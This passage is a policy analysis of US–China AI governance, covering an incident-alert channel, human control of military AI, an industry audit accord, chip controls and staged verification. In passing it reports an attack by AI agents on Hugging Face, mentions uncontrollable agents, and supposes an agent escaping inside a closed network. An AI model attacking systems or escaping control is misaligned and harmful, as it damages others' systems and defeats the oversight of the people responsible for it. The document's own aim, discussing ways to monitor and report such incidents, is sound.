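Exchanging best practices means sharing methods, but neither country would have to test a particular model, share test results, or delay a release because of them. The exchange could still be useful, because an agreement with evaluation triggers would need tests that both sides accept. It also carries a small risk, since a developer that knows exactly how a test works can train a model to pass it.

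World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*, citing CNBC, reports that Bessent made no commitment to limit AI development. This probably explains the lack of a verification clause better than any disagreement over inspectors does, because inspectors have nothing to check if neither state has promised to stay below a limit.

### When would a state have to report?

The incident channel is the only part of the agreement that resembles a conditional trigger. It is much less complete than the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states agreed after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster to address a similar problem.

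| | Nuclear accident convention | US–China AI channel, as described so far |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A release of radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another state | "Serious incidents", undefined |
| What the report must contain | Time, place and nature of the accident, then details such as its likely cause and the material released | Not stated |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | "Promptly", in a summary of Bessent's speech |
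| Who checks | No inspectors, but other states can detect radiation themselves | Not stated |
| What follows from silence | No fixed penalty | Not stated |

Judging by the public descriptions, each government decides for itself whether an event counts as serious and what to tell the other. It may not even have a duty to report, because a channel that lets a state send an alert doesn't require it to send one. By default, a government that is unsure about an event does not report it.

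Bessent has mentioned some subjects that could become triggers. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that he wanted to discuss responses to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. But the wording of a trigger would matter a great deal. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was serious by most standards, but it is much easier to dispute that it threatened national security, which is the test in the September proposal.

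The nuclear convention works without inspectors partly because radiation spreads to places where other countries can detect it. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. An AI agent that escapes inside a closed network may leave no trace that another country can detect, so other countries would depend heavily on the affected country's report.

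The absence of an incident report is more informative when states report reliably. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country has a serious AI incident in a given month. If it reports 95% of its incidents, a month without a report lowers the probability that one occurred to about 0.6%. If it reports only 30%, the probability falls only to about 7%, and its rival has learned almost nothing. The two governments could improve on this by agreeing on a short list of events that always require a report, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer system in the other country, and by exchanging a message every month even if there were no incidents. A government that hid an incident would then have to make a false statement, which is riskier than keeping quiet.

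### Shenzhen and the promise of guardrails

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. These rules differ, since an AI system that chose a single target for a drone without human involvement would break the second but might be allowed under the first.

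VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no statement released after the talks mentions the understanding, so the written record doesn't show which one the presidents meant. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a more general Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

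TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard even with a written rule. Satellites can detect a missile launch but not who authorised it, and an accused state could always produce an officer who had pressed the button. An officer's presence doesn't guarantee real control either. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. For now, the Trump-Xi understanding is best read as a statement of intent. Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower one in November 2024, agreeing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

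On 20 November Trump also announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a change from before the September summit, when he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). But WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which could be their next chance to settle these details.

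No official from either government proposes inspections or declarations of computing power in any of these accounts. Someone may have raised them in private, but the public positions make that fairly unlikely. According to VOA, Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would presumably include an international inspectorate. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), China's foreign ministry spokesman said the country wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. That could one day give inspectors an institution to work for, but the spokesman did not mention inspections.

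### An accord between the White House and AI companies

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that was the closest thing to outside checking in this period. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding.

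The accord partly settles who checks compliance by using an external auditor, while the agreements with China don't address the question. But the accord has no legal force, so a company that disagrees with its auditor can carry on and accept the bad publicity. An auditor's report also wouldn't reassure China much unless Chinese officials could see it and had reason to trust its author. They would have to accept an American company's evidence about itself, checked by someone the company or the US government had approved.

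The accord could still make a later treaty easier. Companies that keep records for an auditor or work with embedded evaluators have to organise their evidence, which inspectors could eventually use. China's rules on public AI services might have a similar effect on companies there. Neither country would then have to build its system of evidence from nothing, although each would still have to give the other access to it.

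### Chip controls beside the talks

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. The most advanced chip China could buy was still NVIDIA's H200, under licence. After the trip, Trump said that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, though he added that China would then make its own.

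American officials treat the controls and the talks as separate. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), they kept the controls out of September's alert proposal. Bessent said in November that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". But he did link the controls to safety by arguing that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On that view, a restriction that slows China is itself a safety measure, so the United States has less reason to trade it for monitoring.

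The Chinese announcements of the dialogue don't mention the controls either. But China's commerce ministry describes the AI dialogue as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, under the same two officials. That would make it easy for China to bring up chips later, for instance by asking for looser controls in return for more openness. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

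The MIRI draft makes this exchange explicit by offering states easier access to chips if they join and accept monitoring. Current policy withholds the best chips and offers no way to earn them. The United States could still offer those chips later, but the offer may lose value. Bessent says China is ordering few H200s as it builds its own chip industry, though he thinks that industry is many years behind. If China eventually stops needing American chips, the United States will have less to offer in return for inspections, and its sales records will be less useful for locating China's computing power.

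### Declarations and hotlines first

Scher and colleagues do not expect states to adopt the whole MIRI draft at once. Its Appendix C starts with measures such as declarations and hotlines and adds limits and inspections later. Of these early measures, the United States and China have agreed on a hotline but have not started on declarations.

There is a good case for this order. A hotline reveals no secrets and costs very little, so neither government needs to trust the other before setting one up. Early declarations would record older chips before they become harder to trace, and the wait before inspections would give engineers time to develop verification tools. Work on these tools could start before a binding agreement takes effect, as it did with the test-ban treaty's sensors.

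Scher and colleagues also see a risk in delay, since AI development continues while states work through the early stages, and dangerous systems could arrive before any limit applies. They assume that efficiency triples each year, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that starts two years late would allow systems as capable as a limit of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would allow today. The latter figure is about three times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

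Early stages can also become a substitute for later ones. A government with a hotline and a regular dialogue can tell its public that it is managing the risk, so it has less reason to accept inspectors. If each new stage needs a new agreement between the two states, the default is to stay at the current stage, and either state can prevent the next one by doing nothing.

Drafters could reverse that default by giving each stage a starting date. For example, declarations of large data centres might begin six months after the hotline opens, and visits to a few of those sites a year later, unless both governments agreed to wait. A reluctant state could still refuse to comply, but it would have to do so openly. The preparations would need firm dates too, because visits that began before inspectors had workable methods would prove little and could discredit the later stages. Agreeing on the timetable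 would be far harder than agreeing to talk, and would probably cause the two governments' first real dispute about verification.
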